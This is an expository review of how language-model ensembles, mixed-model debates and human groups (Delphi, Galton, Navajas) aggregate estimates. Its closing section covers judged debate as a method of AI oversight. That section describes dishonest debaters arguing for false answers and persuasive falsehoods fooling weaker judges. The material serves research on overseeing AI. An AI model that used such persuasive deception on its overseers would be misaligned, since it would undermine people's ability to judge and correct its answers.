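Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much copies differ. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1, and split each error into two parts:

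error of one answer = the model's average error on that question + the deviation of this answer

Averaging answers from copies of a model reduces only their deviations from the copies' shared average. For the median model, the copies' average error on each question accounted for 91% of the variance, so pooling thirty copies gave an error only 1.7% lower than that of a single answer. Pooling thirty answers with no shared bias on each question would have lowered it by 74% to 79%.

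Discussion did not reduce the error that the copies shared, either. After two rounds of revision, the spread among five copies had fallen by 93%, but the model's average errors had hardly changed, and copies that revised without peers improved at least as much. The copies differed mostly by chance, so they had almost no new information to exchange. However, these models answered without extended reasoning, and a rough estimate gives a reader little to check. Discussion among copies did help in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where a minority of copies sometimes had a correct solution to show.

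### Measuring shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large collections of published answers to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did accurate models from different developers. The random baseline is too low, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

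Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and adjust for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when they choose according to their own probabilities. Expected agreement is the probability that they would choose the same option if they kept their accuracies but answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653. If they agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is 0.28. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were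 more similar.

This measure counts agreement on correct answers as well as on wrong ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that a group is at risk only when its members fail together. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. Their baseline uses the other models' errors on each question, to account for wrong answers that many models choose. Among 38 models on ten tests, agreement exceeded this baseline by about 14% of the largest possible excess.

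The excess was about 17% for pairs whose ordinary writing was most alike and 9% for pairs whose writing was least alike. Tieman and Markou measured similarity by how well a compression program could shorten two models' texts together, after adjusting for character frequency. This measure might help someone choose models for a group, but they did not test whether groups chosen this way are more accurate.

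### Do stronger models share more errors?

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the comparison with recent models. Each model judged which response was better in 400 pairs with known labels.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
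| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models came from three different companies but still had the most correlated errors. Adding the weaker judges raised the effective number of votes but made the majority vote less accurate than that of the three strongest models alone.

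Mistakes in the labels could explain part of the rise. Suppose 3% of labels are wrong and models otherwise err independently. Two models that truly err 5% of the time would appear to have an error correlation of 0.33, because every wrong label counts against both of them. For two models that err 35% of the time, the same labels would produce a correlation of only 0.01. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed their estimate, but they ran this check on the open-weight judges, for which label mistakes matter least. Strong models clearly share errors, but it is less certain how fast the correlation rises with capability.

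### What mixing gains without discussion

Suppose three copies of a model always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, so their vote is also right 70% of the time. Three different models with the same accuracy and independent errors would reach 78.4% by voting. If they then discussed the questions and reached 80%, they would beat the copies by ten points, but only 1.6 of those points would come from discussion.

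Mixing real models can improve accuracy a lot or not at all. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that on formal logic, an eight-member mixture of models beat the best single model by as much as 14 points, and that mixing helped both votes and debates. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that pooling five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% relative to teams of copies. But they also scored 4,928 mixtures of their 15 models, and none did significantly better than copies of the most accurate one. The harm from a weaker model's lower accuracy can outweigh the benefit of its different errors.

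*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed a right answer that some model had given on about 14% of the questions. Some of those right answers were luck, since one of 15 models will often guess the right option. The rest would be hard to recover by discussion, because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and so would usually appear to confirm one another.

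### Mixed-model debate on test questions

The best-known argument for mixing models comes from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*. They first tested five debate designs with copies of one model, using four models and nine benchmarks. None of the designs significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, with the number of model calls held roughly equal across the debate designs:

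| Test | One answer | Vote | Discussion (2023 protocol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.7% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.8% | 66.3% | 62.8% |
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 95.7% | 94.9% |
| MATH | 72.9% | 74.0% | 75.4% |

MATH, a set of competition problems, is an exception where same-model discussion beat the vote. A second debate design also scored above the vote, at 75.9%.

Zhang and colleagues then sent each call at random to either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. In all four designs they tested this way, the mixed debate beat the average of the two same-model debates, and in three it beat the better of the two. They conclude that debate should use different models. But as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, they compared the mixed debates with single answers, not with a vote among the two models. The results therefore support mixing models but don't show that discussion is necessary.

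Ferreira and colleagues ran the missing comparison between discussion and voting for small models. A second round of discussion had raised the accuracy of mixed teams, but a vote among the same models with an equal budget did as well or better. In case a simple vote was distorting the comparison, they also weighted each model's vote by its accuracy p on the task and, separately, by log(p/(1 − p)). The logarithmic weights are the best choice for independent voters with two options. With four or five options, they can make the vote less accurate, because a model that is right 45% of the time gets a negative weight despite doing far better than chance. Discussion never beat the best of the three voting methods.

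Other studies compare debates among different models with debates among copies of one model. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debates among three different small models mostly scored between the worst and the best same-model debates. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that mixed teams of ten did worse than the best same-model team in six of eight cases. On hard grade-school problems, five copies of Qwen and five of Llama scored 33.7% after debating, compared with 58.8% for ten copies of Qwen. The clear exception was a team of Llama and Ministral, which scored 62.0% on the same problems, compared with 39.3% for the all-Llama team and 20.7% for the all-Ministral team. A gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but a comparison with same-model debates cannot separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of discussion.

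Debate preserves more independence in mixed teams than in same-model teams. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the limit that a debating team's effective number of independent votes approaches as the team grows. On three tests, this limit was between 1.2 and 1.7 for same-model teams and between 1.8 and 2.9 for teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral.

### Forecasts by three leading models of 2025

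The evidence for discussion is better on forecasting. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested groups of three on 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus. Group members first forecast independently, then read one another's forecasts and reasons and forecast again. Each group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. The members either all received the same background facts or each received a different part of them.

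They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast that gave it 80% scores 0.22, 50% scores 0.69, and 20% scores 1.61. Lower is better, and confident mistakes score highest.

| Group and evidence | Before discussion | After discussion | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models, shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
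| Mixed models, divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same model, shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same model, divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Each group is compared with its own independent median, so the gain for mixed groups is over a mixed-model vote. With shared evidence, mixed groups ended 0.064 ahead of same-model groups. Of this, 0.024 was there before discussion, 0.020 came from mixed groups improving, and 0.020 came from same-model groups getting worse. The mixed groups' improvement is small, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from about 60.6% to 61.8%.

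Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for the number of tests. If discussion had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.0125, and the p-value for mixed models with shared evidence is above that. The contrast between mixed and same-model groups is slightly stronger evidence. With shared evidence, their changes differ by 0.040. If the two sets of forecasts were independent, chance would produce a difference that large a little over 1% of the time. With divided evidence, chance could easily produce the difference.

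The study provides little evidence about pooling information, because the background facts did not significantly improve the independent forecasts. It also did not equalize computation, since discussion doubled the number of forecasts and added text to read. But the same-model groups also made a second forecast and read more text without improving, so extra computation alone probably does not explain the gain.

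### A chat among three small models

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) adapted a procedure from experiments with people. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each answered a question alone. They then tried to agree on one answer in a chat of up to ten rounds, using very short messages. In most of the studies, each model then read the transcript and gave a final private answer, which could differ from the group's.

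In the first study, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar in each of 14 photographs. The true counts ranged from 38 to 589. The researchers measured each error on a base-10 logarithmic scale and squared it. The last column converts the average squared error into a typical factor by which estimates were too high or too low.

| Estimate | Average squared error | Typical factor |
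|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Average of a group's three first estimates | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Group's agreed estimate | 0.164 | 2.5 |
| One model's private estimate after the chat | 0.159 | 2.5 |

Averaging accounts for the first improvement and the chat for the second. When the models answered privately, they kept what they had gained. In another condition, they saw only one another's numbers and revised once. This improved their estimates, but less than the chat did (p = 0.0014). The chat allowed many more turns, so the reasons the models exchanged may not account for the whole difference.

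In the second study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which had chosen half of them for oral presentation and rejected the rest. The rating a group agreed on predicted these decisions better than the average of its members' first ratings. The improvement was 0.25 standard deviations of the differences between groups, compared with 0.40 for the jars. On 82 of the papers, every model gave the agreed rating again when it rated privately afterwards.

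Another study covered 44 questions about who would win each group and each knockout match at the 2026 football World Cup. The improvement over the group's own average was 0.29 standard deviations, and the pooled forecasts were more accurate with discussion on 31 of the 44 questions. They did about as well as prices on the betting market Polymarket, although the models could not search for news. The researchers scored the probability that each forecast gave to the market's favourite, and favourites won 35 times, so discussion might have helped partly by making the models more confident in favourites. Discussion also helped in a further study, on monitoring AI agents.

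Some of the p-values are misleadingly small because their calculation treats repeated groups as independent even when the groups judge the same photograph or paper. The comparison across the 44 football questions avoids this problem and still favours discussion (p = 0.0016).

For the jars, none of the three models significantly improved on the average of its own independent estimates by discussing in groups of three copies, and the same was true on the 20 papers for which the researchers tried this. Discussion used more computation than voting, since a chat could take up to 30 further calls after the three first answers. Averaging more independent estimates would probably not have matched discussion in mixed groups, though, because for the jars the average of 36 independent estimates was still worse than the average of 12 agreed ones. The groups of copies also had the extra calls and did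 not gain from them, so computation alone is unlikely to have helped the mixed groups.

### Learning from peers or following the best one

A plain average gives every model equal weight. Discussion could improve on it simply by moving a mixed group's estimate towards that of its most accurate model. A group of copies can't gain this way because no copy is inherently more accurate than the others. Suppose the correct answer on a logarithmic scale is 2.5 and three models estimate 2.4, 2.0 and 1.9. Their average is 2.1. If discussion gave half the weight to the first model and a quarter to each of the others, the group's estimate would be 2.175 and its squared error would fall from 0.16 to 0.11, even if the discussion added no information about the jar. The first model's estimate alone would have a squared error of 0.01.

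The results of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues fit this explanation. Gemini's independent answers were more accurate than the mixed groups' agreed answers for both jars and football, and Claude's were more accurate for papers. The researchers reply that nobody could have known in advance which model would be best, since this changed with the task. That is a good reason to have models discuss a new kind of question, but anyone with a few dozen solved examples could estimate each model's accuracy and weight its answers accordingly. Comparing the groups' answers with this weighted average would show how much discussion adds.

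Weighting cannot explain every gain from mixing. In *AgentFugue* (2026), different models shared notes while working on long tasks, and they used the notes several times as much as teams of copies did. The weaker models gained most, but even the strongest, Kimi, scored a few points higher than when it worked alone. The best model in a group can improve only by getting something useful from the others, and on a long task their notes can contain findings it would otherwise have had to make itself.

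## Human groups: averaging, Delphi and discussion

Researchers compared averaging with discussion among people long before anyone tried either with language models. Many of their experiments ask for estimates or forecasts, such as the height of a tower or the probability of a war. A group can average such answers instead of choosing one. The best answer is also harder to recognise than in a logic puzzle, because nobody can prove that an estimate is right.

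### Why averaging works

The classic example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198, an error of less than 1%. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's working papers to correct the median to 1,208 pounds and the true weight to 1,197, which was also the mean guess. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a quarter of them at 1,162 pounds or below and another quarter at 1,236 or above.

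For any set of guesses,

average squared error of one guess = squared error of the mean + variance of the guesses

The variance is never negative, so by this measure the mean is at least as accurate as a typical member, though the best member may beat it. How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors point in different directions. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess:

| Guesses | Mean | Squared error of the mean | Variance | Average squared error of one guess |
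|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 90, 110, 130 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 90, 110, 130, 150 | 120 | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| 105, 115, 125, 135 | 120 | 400 | 125 | 525 |

In the first row, the errors cancel. In the second, every guess is 20 higher, and adding more people with the same bias would not remove it from the mean. In the third, the same four people have each moved their guesses halfway towards the mean. Individual guesses are much more accurate, but the mean has not changed. The guesses are closer together, and the true value is now outside their range.

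The mean guess in Plymouth was exactly right partly by luck. By Wallis's ranking, 434 people guessed too high and 352 too low, but the low guesses missed by more on average, and the errors happened to cancel out.

### How Delphi replaced the meeting

In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, wanted to get more out of a panel of experts than an average of their first opinions. They distrusted meetings for three reasons, which Dalkey (1969) gives in *The Delphi Method*. The people who talk most have the most influence, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves individual or group interests and does nothing to solve the problem. Members also feel pressure to conform, which the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown can distort even simple judgements.

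Delphi, which grew out of work that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer did in 1953, keeps the exchange of opinions but removes the meeting:

1. An organiser sends the question to each participant, who answers alone.
2. The organiser calculates the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and may ask people outside that range for their reasons.
3. Everyone receives this summary without names and answers again.
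4. After two or more rounds, the organiser takes the median of the latest answers as the group's estimate.

Anonymity is meant to stop forceful or senior members from dominating, and the summaries leave out irrelevant talk. The final median counts everyone's answer, so members don't have to agree. Even so, Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that a wide spread of answers in the first round usually narrows in each later one.

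### Dalkey's experiments

In 1968, RAND tested the Delphi method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered about 350 questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

One experiment compared Delphi with meetings. Two groups of five graduate students each discussed ten questions face to face and answered another ten by questionnaire over four rounds. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer to 13 questions and the meetings to seven. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 26% of the time. The meetings were well organised, with members required to list everything relevant they knew, work out the answer in several ways and compare the results.

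In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions three times, first alone, then after seeing the group's median and middle range, and finally after discussing the questions in groups of two or three. The feedback brought the median of all 23 closer to the truth on eight questions and moved it further away on four. The discussions then improved nine medians and worsened eight. Dalkey concludes that discussion makes estimates worse more often than not. These two experiments are too small to show that, but they give no sign that discussion beats a plain median.

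The evidence for anonymous feedback is stronger. Across all the experiments that Dalkey tabulates, the median improved on 89 questions, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce. However, the improvements were small, and the answers converged much more than they gained in accuracy. A narrow spread of answers was a good sign that the median was accurate before feedback, but the same spread went with a larger error afterwards. Similarly, unanimity among model instances is weaker evidence of accuracy once they have talked.

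Convergence by itself does not improve an average, as the third row of the table shows. Dalkey found that the average improved partly because participants who kept their first estimates tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. With the earlier guesses of 90, 110, 130 and 150 and a true value of 100, the mean is 120. If the two most accurate people keep their guesses and the other two move halfway to the mean, the new guesses are 90, 110, 125 and 135, and the mean improves to 115. If the two least accurate people keep theirs instead, the mean rises to 125. People also drifted slightly towards the truth for reasons that could not be identified from the data.

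In a controlled test, one group received statistics along with summaries of the reasons behind outlying estimates, and another received only the statistics. The group given reasons improved no more than the other.

### Delphi's record

RAND, which invented Delphi, also published a critique of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged people to stop using it until experiments had established its principles.

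*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Rowe and Wright, found that Delphi was more accurate than a statistical average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts don't show how much the methods differed in accuracy, and Rowe and Wright warn that Delphi in the laboratory differs in important ways from what its inventors had in mind. Dalkey's participants, for instance, were students who were not experts on the subjects they were asked about, such as telephones in Africa.

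### Four methods on one task

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, measured how much the methods differed. They put 227 students into 44 groups, 11 for each method, and asked ten questions whose answers were percentages. One question stated that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and asked for the figure in 2000. Face-to-face groups discussed each question and agreed on an answer. In a *nominal group*, members wrote estimates separately, discussed them, then wrote final estimates separately. Delphi groups exchanged anonymous estimates and comments by computer and revised once. In a prediction market, members traded contracts that paid out according to the correct answer, and the last price was the group's estimate.

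| Method | Group's answer | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face meeting | Agreed estimate | 7.21 |
| Prediction market | Last price | 7.07 |
| Nominal group | Median of final estimates | 5.92 |
| Delphi | Median of second-round estimates | 5.62 |

The four methods did not differ significantly overall. Delphi was significantly better than meetings on two questions and never significantly worse, while markets were significantly worse than meetings on three and never significantly better. With 11 groups per method, the experiment could have missed a real difference of a point or so. Graefe and Armstrong think the meetings benefited because the students had no bosses in the room.

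The more useful comparison is with the estimates people made before any exchange. A single Delphi participant's first estimate was off by about 9.2 points. Averaging each group's first estimates would have cut the error to about 6.2, and the Delphi procedure cut it to 5.6. For nominal groups, the same three figures were 9.0, 6.3 and 5.9. Averaging therefore accounted for roughly 85% of the improvement in both cases, and communication for the rest. Communication's share may be even smaller, because Graefe and Armstrong took the mean of the first estimates but the median of the final ones, and switching to the median could have reduced the error by itself. Only Delphi's gain over the first-round mean was statistically significant.

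Members of these groups had little information to share, because Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which no member was likely to have special knowledge. They expect structured methods to do better when members hold different facts, as in a hidden profile.

Accuracy also had little to do with how people felt about the process. Participants liked nominal groups and meetings best and found markets difficult. Yet those in meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers. Delphi participants had the most confidence, but they also reported the most disagreement.

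### Seeing other people's numbers

Delphi's critics doubted that feedback helped. In 2011, Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing argued that it undermines the wisdom of crowds. They had 144 students in Zurich estimate the answers to six factual questions five times each. Some saw the average of the others' latest estimates, some saw every estimate and some saw neither. Where people saw others' numbers, their estimates moved closer together, but the average became no more accurate. Participants nevertheless grew more confident. This matches the third row of the table of guesses, where agreement grows and the bias stays. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one Dalkey found.

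Becker, Brackbill and Centola got a more favourable result in 2017, with 1,360 people in online groups of 40. Participants again saw only numbers, but the researchers varied whose. The group's average moved closer to the truth when everyone saw a few others' estimates and all participants were equally visible. If everyone instead saw the same central person's estimate, the average moved towards it, whether it was good or bad.

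With the four guesses of 90, 110, 130 and 150, the mean rises from 120 to 135 if the person who guessed 150 is at the centre and the others move halfway towards that number. If the person who guessed 110 is at the centre instead, the mean improves to 115. In an evenly connected group these pulls largely cancel, leaving the effect that Dalkey had described, because people with more accurate estimates revised them less. The network experiment supports one of RAND's original complaints about meetings, that when one member dominates, the outcome depends on whether that member is right.

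In both experiments, the researchers calculated the group's answer from separate estimates. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) uses this to distinguish crowd averaging from collective problem-solving, in which the members reach agreement themselves. The next experiments combined the two approaches.

### Averaging many small discussions

In 2018, Navajas and colleagues published an experiment with about 5,000 people at a live event. Each person estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed half of the questions and tried to agree on a figure for each, after which everyone could revise their estimates privately (WBGO, 2018). The average of the groups' agreed figures was more accurate than the average of the individual first estimates. Even the average from four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average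 from thousands of individuals.

Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling but points out that about a minute per question is not long for five people to discuss anything, and that the live setting gives limited insight into what the groups did.

Some gain of this kind can come from ignoring absurd answers. Suppose five people put the Eiffel Tower at 200, 280, 310, 350 and 1,500 metres. Their mean is 528, far above the true height of 330. A group that dismisses the last guess and averages the rest gets 285, although nobody has learned anything about the tower. The median, 310, is closer still and requires no discussion. Discussion should therefore be tested against the median as well as the mean. Dalkey's discussions did not beat the median. Graefe and Armstrong's questions asked for percentages, which could not exceed 100, so wild guesses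 could do less damage to the mean.

Barrera-Lemarchand et al. list three replications of the small-group result: Pescetelli et al. (2021), Dezecache et al. (2022) and Espina Mairal et al. (2024). Dezecache et al. extended the result from general knowledge to forecasts. Their team included Bahrami, one of the original experimenters, so their study only partly meets Stafford's wish for a replication by outsiders.

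### What successful groups talk about

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also published a study in 2026 to find out what happens in a good discussion. ScienceAlert reports that it involved 900 people in three experiments. In the first, groups of four talked in chat rooms without instructions on how to proceed. Groups that split a question into smaller parts were more accurate than groups that mainly traded their first guesses. Members participated fairly evenly, so one clever member doing all the work does not explain the difference.

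That comparison cannot show that splitting the question made groups more accurate, because better-informed groups may be more inclined to split it. In the second experiment, some groups were therefore told to share and average their estimates, and others to estimate the parts and combine them. The groups that estimated the parts were consistently more accurate. In the third experiment, everyone estimated the parts and combined them, half of them alone and half in groups, and the groups still did better.

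Fermi estimation is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. To estimate the number of steps in a monument, one can guess the number of floors and the number of steps between floors, then multiply. This helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole. For example, a direct guess might typically be off by a factor of four, and a guess for each of three parts by a factor of 1.5. If the errors in the parts are independent, multiplying the three guesses gives an answer that is typically off by a factor of about two. A group can also rely on a different member for each part, which isn't possible when it only averages finished answers.

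The second experiment is good evidence that reasoning together beats averaging first guesses. The third is harder to interpret, since four people should beat one even without talking. It supports discussion only to the extent that groups also beat the average of several people who each split up the question alone. The results are also hard to reconcile with Dalkey's, where meetings lost to questionnaires by 13 to seven even though their members had instructions to work out each answer in several ways from what they knew. Ten students are too few to settle the question.

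### Forecasting teams and larger crowds

The best-known evidence on forecasting comes from a two-year tournament on world events, which Mellers and colleagues described in 2014. They assigned some volunteers to forecast alone and others to work in online teams, whose members could share information and explain their reasoning. The teams were more accurate. In the second year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which did better still. The experiment shows that teamwork helped, but it can't isolate the effect of argument, because teammates could also find news for one another over many months.

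Schneider and Schramm cite two studies, by Hanea and colleagues in 2021 and Fraser and colleagues in 2023, in which all the experts had the same background material. Discussion still improved their calibration, meaning that events they gave a 70% probability, for example, came closer to happening 70% of the time.

Mercier and Claidière tested in 2022 whether discussion also helps large groups, which have the most to lose from a fall in diversity. They gave logical, factual and ethical problems to nearly 2,000 people in groups of 22 to 212. On factual questions, discussion made individuals more accurate, and the combined answer either improved or stayed the same. Discussion improved both individual and combined answers on logical problems and had no effect on ethical ones. The loss of diversity that worried Lorenz and his colleagues was thus not enough to cancel the gains.

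### Why one discussion can fail and many succeed

A simple model makes most of these results compatible. Let b be the bias that all estimates share and s the typical size of the variation around it. The average of m independent estimates then has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/m

The estimates can come from individuals or from groups, as long as the groups don't talk to one another. Suppose that individuals have a bias of 20 and a variation of 60, and that discussion in groups of five halves the bias to 10 because members correct one another's reasoning. Because members also follow whoever speaks first, the groups' agreed figures vary by 40, compared with about 27 for plain averages of five people. The typical errors, the square roots of the formula, are as follows.

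| People | Average of separate estimates | Average of agreed estimates from groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.5 | 41.2 |
| 20 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 10.4 |

Discussion increases the error with one group, reduces it slightly with four, and halves it with 200. The benefit grows because averaging across groups removes the variation that discussion added and keeps the reduction in bias. If all 1,000 people talked in one crowd instead, they would produce a single answer, with no others to average it with. An average of thousands of individual guesses has almost no random error, so four groups could beat it in Navajas's experiment only by reducing a shared bias, whether by reasoning well or by discarding absurd guesses.

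The model may also explain why experiments in which people exchange only numbers find so little benefit. Participants see other people's estimates but not the reasons for them, so the exchange can reduce a shared bias only if those who know more change their estimates less. Sharing reasons could help more, but Dalkey's summaries of reasons did not help, possibly because his participants received a few edited remarks from people with extreme views, whereas members of a live group can question a step in an argument and build on it. No experiment described here tested that difference directly.

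In nearly all the procedures that worked, members first made separate estimates. This way, each member contributes something before hearing the others, and anyone can calculate the plain average from the record. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, the meetings were the only conversations that began without separate estimates. The meetings had the largest error, though the difference was not significant.

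AI copies can easily meet some of these conditions. Software can collect first estimates in isolation, hide who wrote what, and run 200 separate discussions as readily as one. But copies share most of their error, and discussion barely reduced it in the experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič. Separate groups of copies share it too, so adding groups leaves b in the formula unchanged and reduces only a term that was already small.

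Copies also lack the differences in knowledge that make human stubbornness useful. A person who refuses to change an answer about the Eiffel Tower may have climbed it. A copy that keeps its answer has the same training as one that changes it, so its persistence helps only if it made a better attempt at the question. Different models are more like people in this respect, which fits the finding that mixed groups gained from the three-stage procedure of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues while groups of copies did not. A single instance can split a question into parts without discussion if prompted to, so a test of discussion among models should compare it with the average of instances that have each done this alone.

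## Debate as a way of overseeing AI

In the procedures described so far, the people or models that exchange arguments also decide the answer. In judged debate, a separate judge decides. People train a model by rewarding good answers, which they cannot do if they cannot tell which answers are good. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues expected it to arise in training advanced AI and proposed judged debate as a way to address it.

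### A contest before a weaker judge

Two debaters, usually copies of one model, each answer a question and argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. In an example from the proposal, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater looks for an objection that its opponent cannot answer rather than listing everything there is to say about the two places, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments.

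The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honest debaters should usually win, and a model trained on many debates should learn to answer honestly from the start, so users can skip the debate and use its first answer. The debaters can also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one, but most experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one.

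### What optimal play could achieve

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. It can solve those in NP if one adviser supplies a proof for it to check. With two debaters who play optimally, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

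For example, suppose a debater claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 78,500. At least one of them must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge can catch the false claim by testing whether that number is prime, without checking the rest of the range.

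Optimal play is a strong assumption because the opponent must know which half has the wrong count. For very large numbers, no practical computer could work this out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check, which loses much of the original proposal's efficiency. The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no mistake in the final check, and it does not establish that training will find optimal play.

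### Which results on peer discussion carry over

Judged debate breaks several premises of the martingale theorem, under which discussion leaves the expected belief in the correct answer unchanged.

The proof requires a reader's belief to equal the average belief of those it reads. A weak judge does not meet this condition because it is less likely to know the answer than the debaters. If the debaters chose their answers freely, the judge could gain just by counting them. When the debaters must defend opposite answers, each answer gets one vote, so debate can help only through the content of the arguments. For example, a judge in the Dirichlet model with weights of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong one would move to 4 and 3, and its belief in the correct answer would fall from 0.60 to 0.57. More rounds would bring it closer to one half.

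The theorem assumes that readers ignore that content, so it cannot show that judged debate fails, and it gives no reason to expect success either. Success depends on whether the judge can recognise correct arguments, which only experiments can determine.

The reward for winning also removes most of the conformity seen among peers. A debater that gives in loses its reward, and it has no vote, so it can't spoil a correct majority. We can therefore learn little about debaters from evidence that copies of a model abandon correct answers under social pressure. That evidence could still apply to the judge, particularly if the judge is a language model that accepts claims because they are stated confidently.

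Three other objections remain. A debater cannot expose a mistake that it shares with its opponent. A false argument can win if it is more persuasive than the true one, and Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Finally, the debate may narrow a dispute to one decisive step that the judge still cannot check. In one of their examples, a judge with no knowledge of advanced algebra must decide whether an inference about "forgetful functors" is valid. The inference's logical form may be enough for the judge to decide, but Irving and colleagues expect this procedure to make readers uneasy.

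### Judges who cannot see the evidence

The first experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for greater intelligence. In 2018, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters who saw the whole image argued for different digits by revealing three pixels each, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, or to 74.4% if the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one false digit at the start. However, the debaters could reveal only true pixel values, and a single honest adviser choosing all six pixels would have done at least as well.

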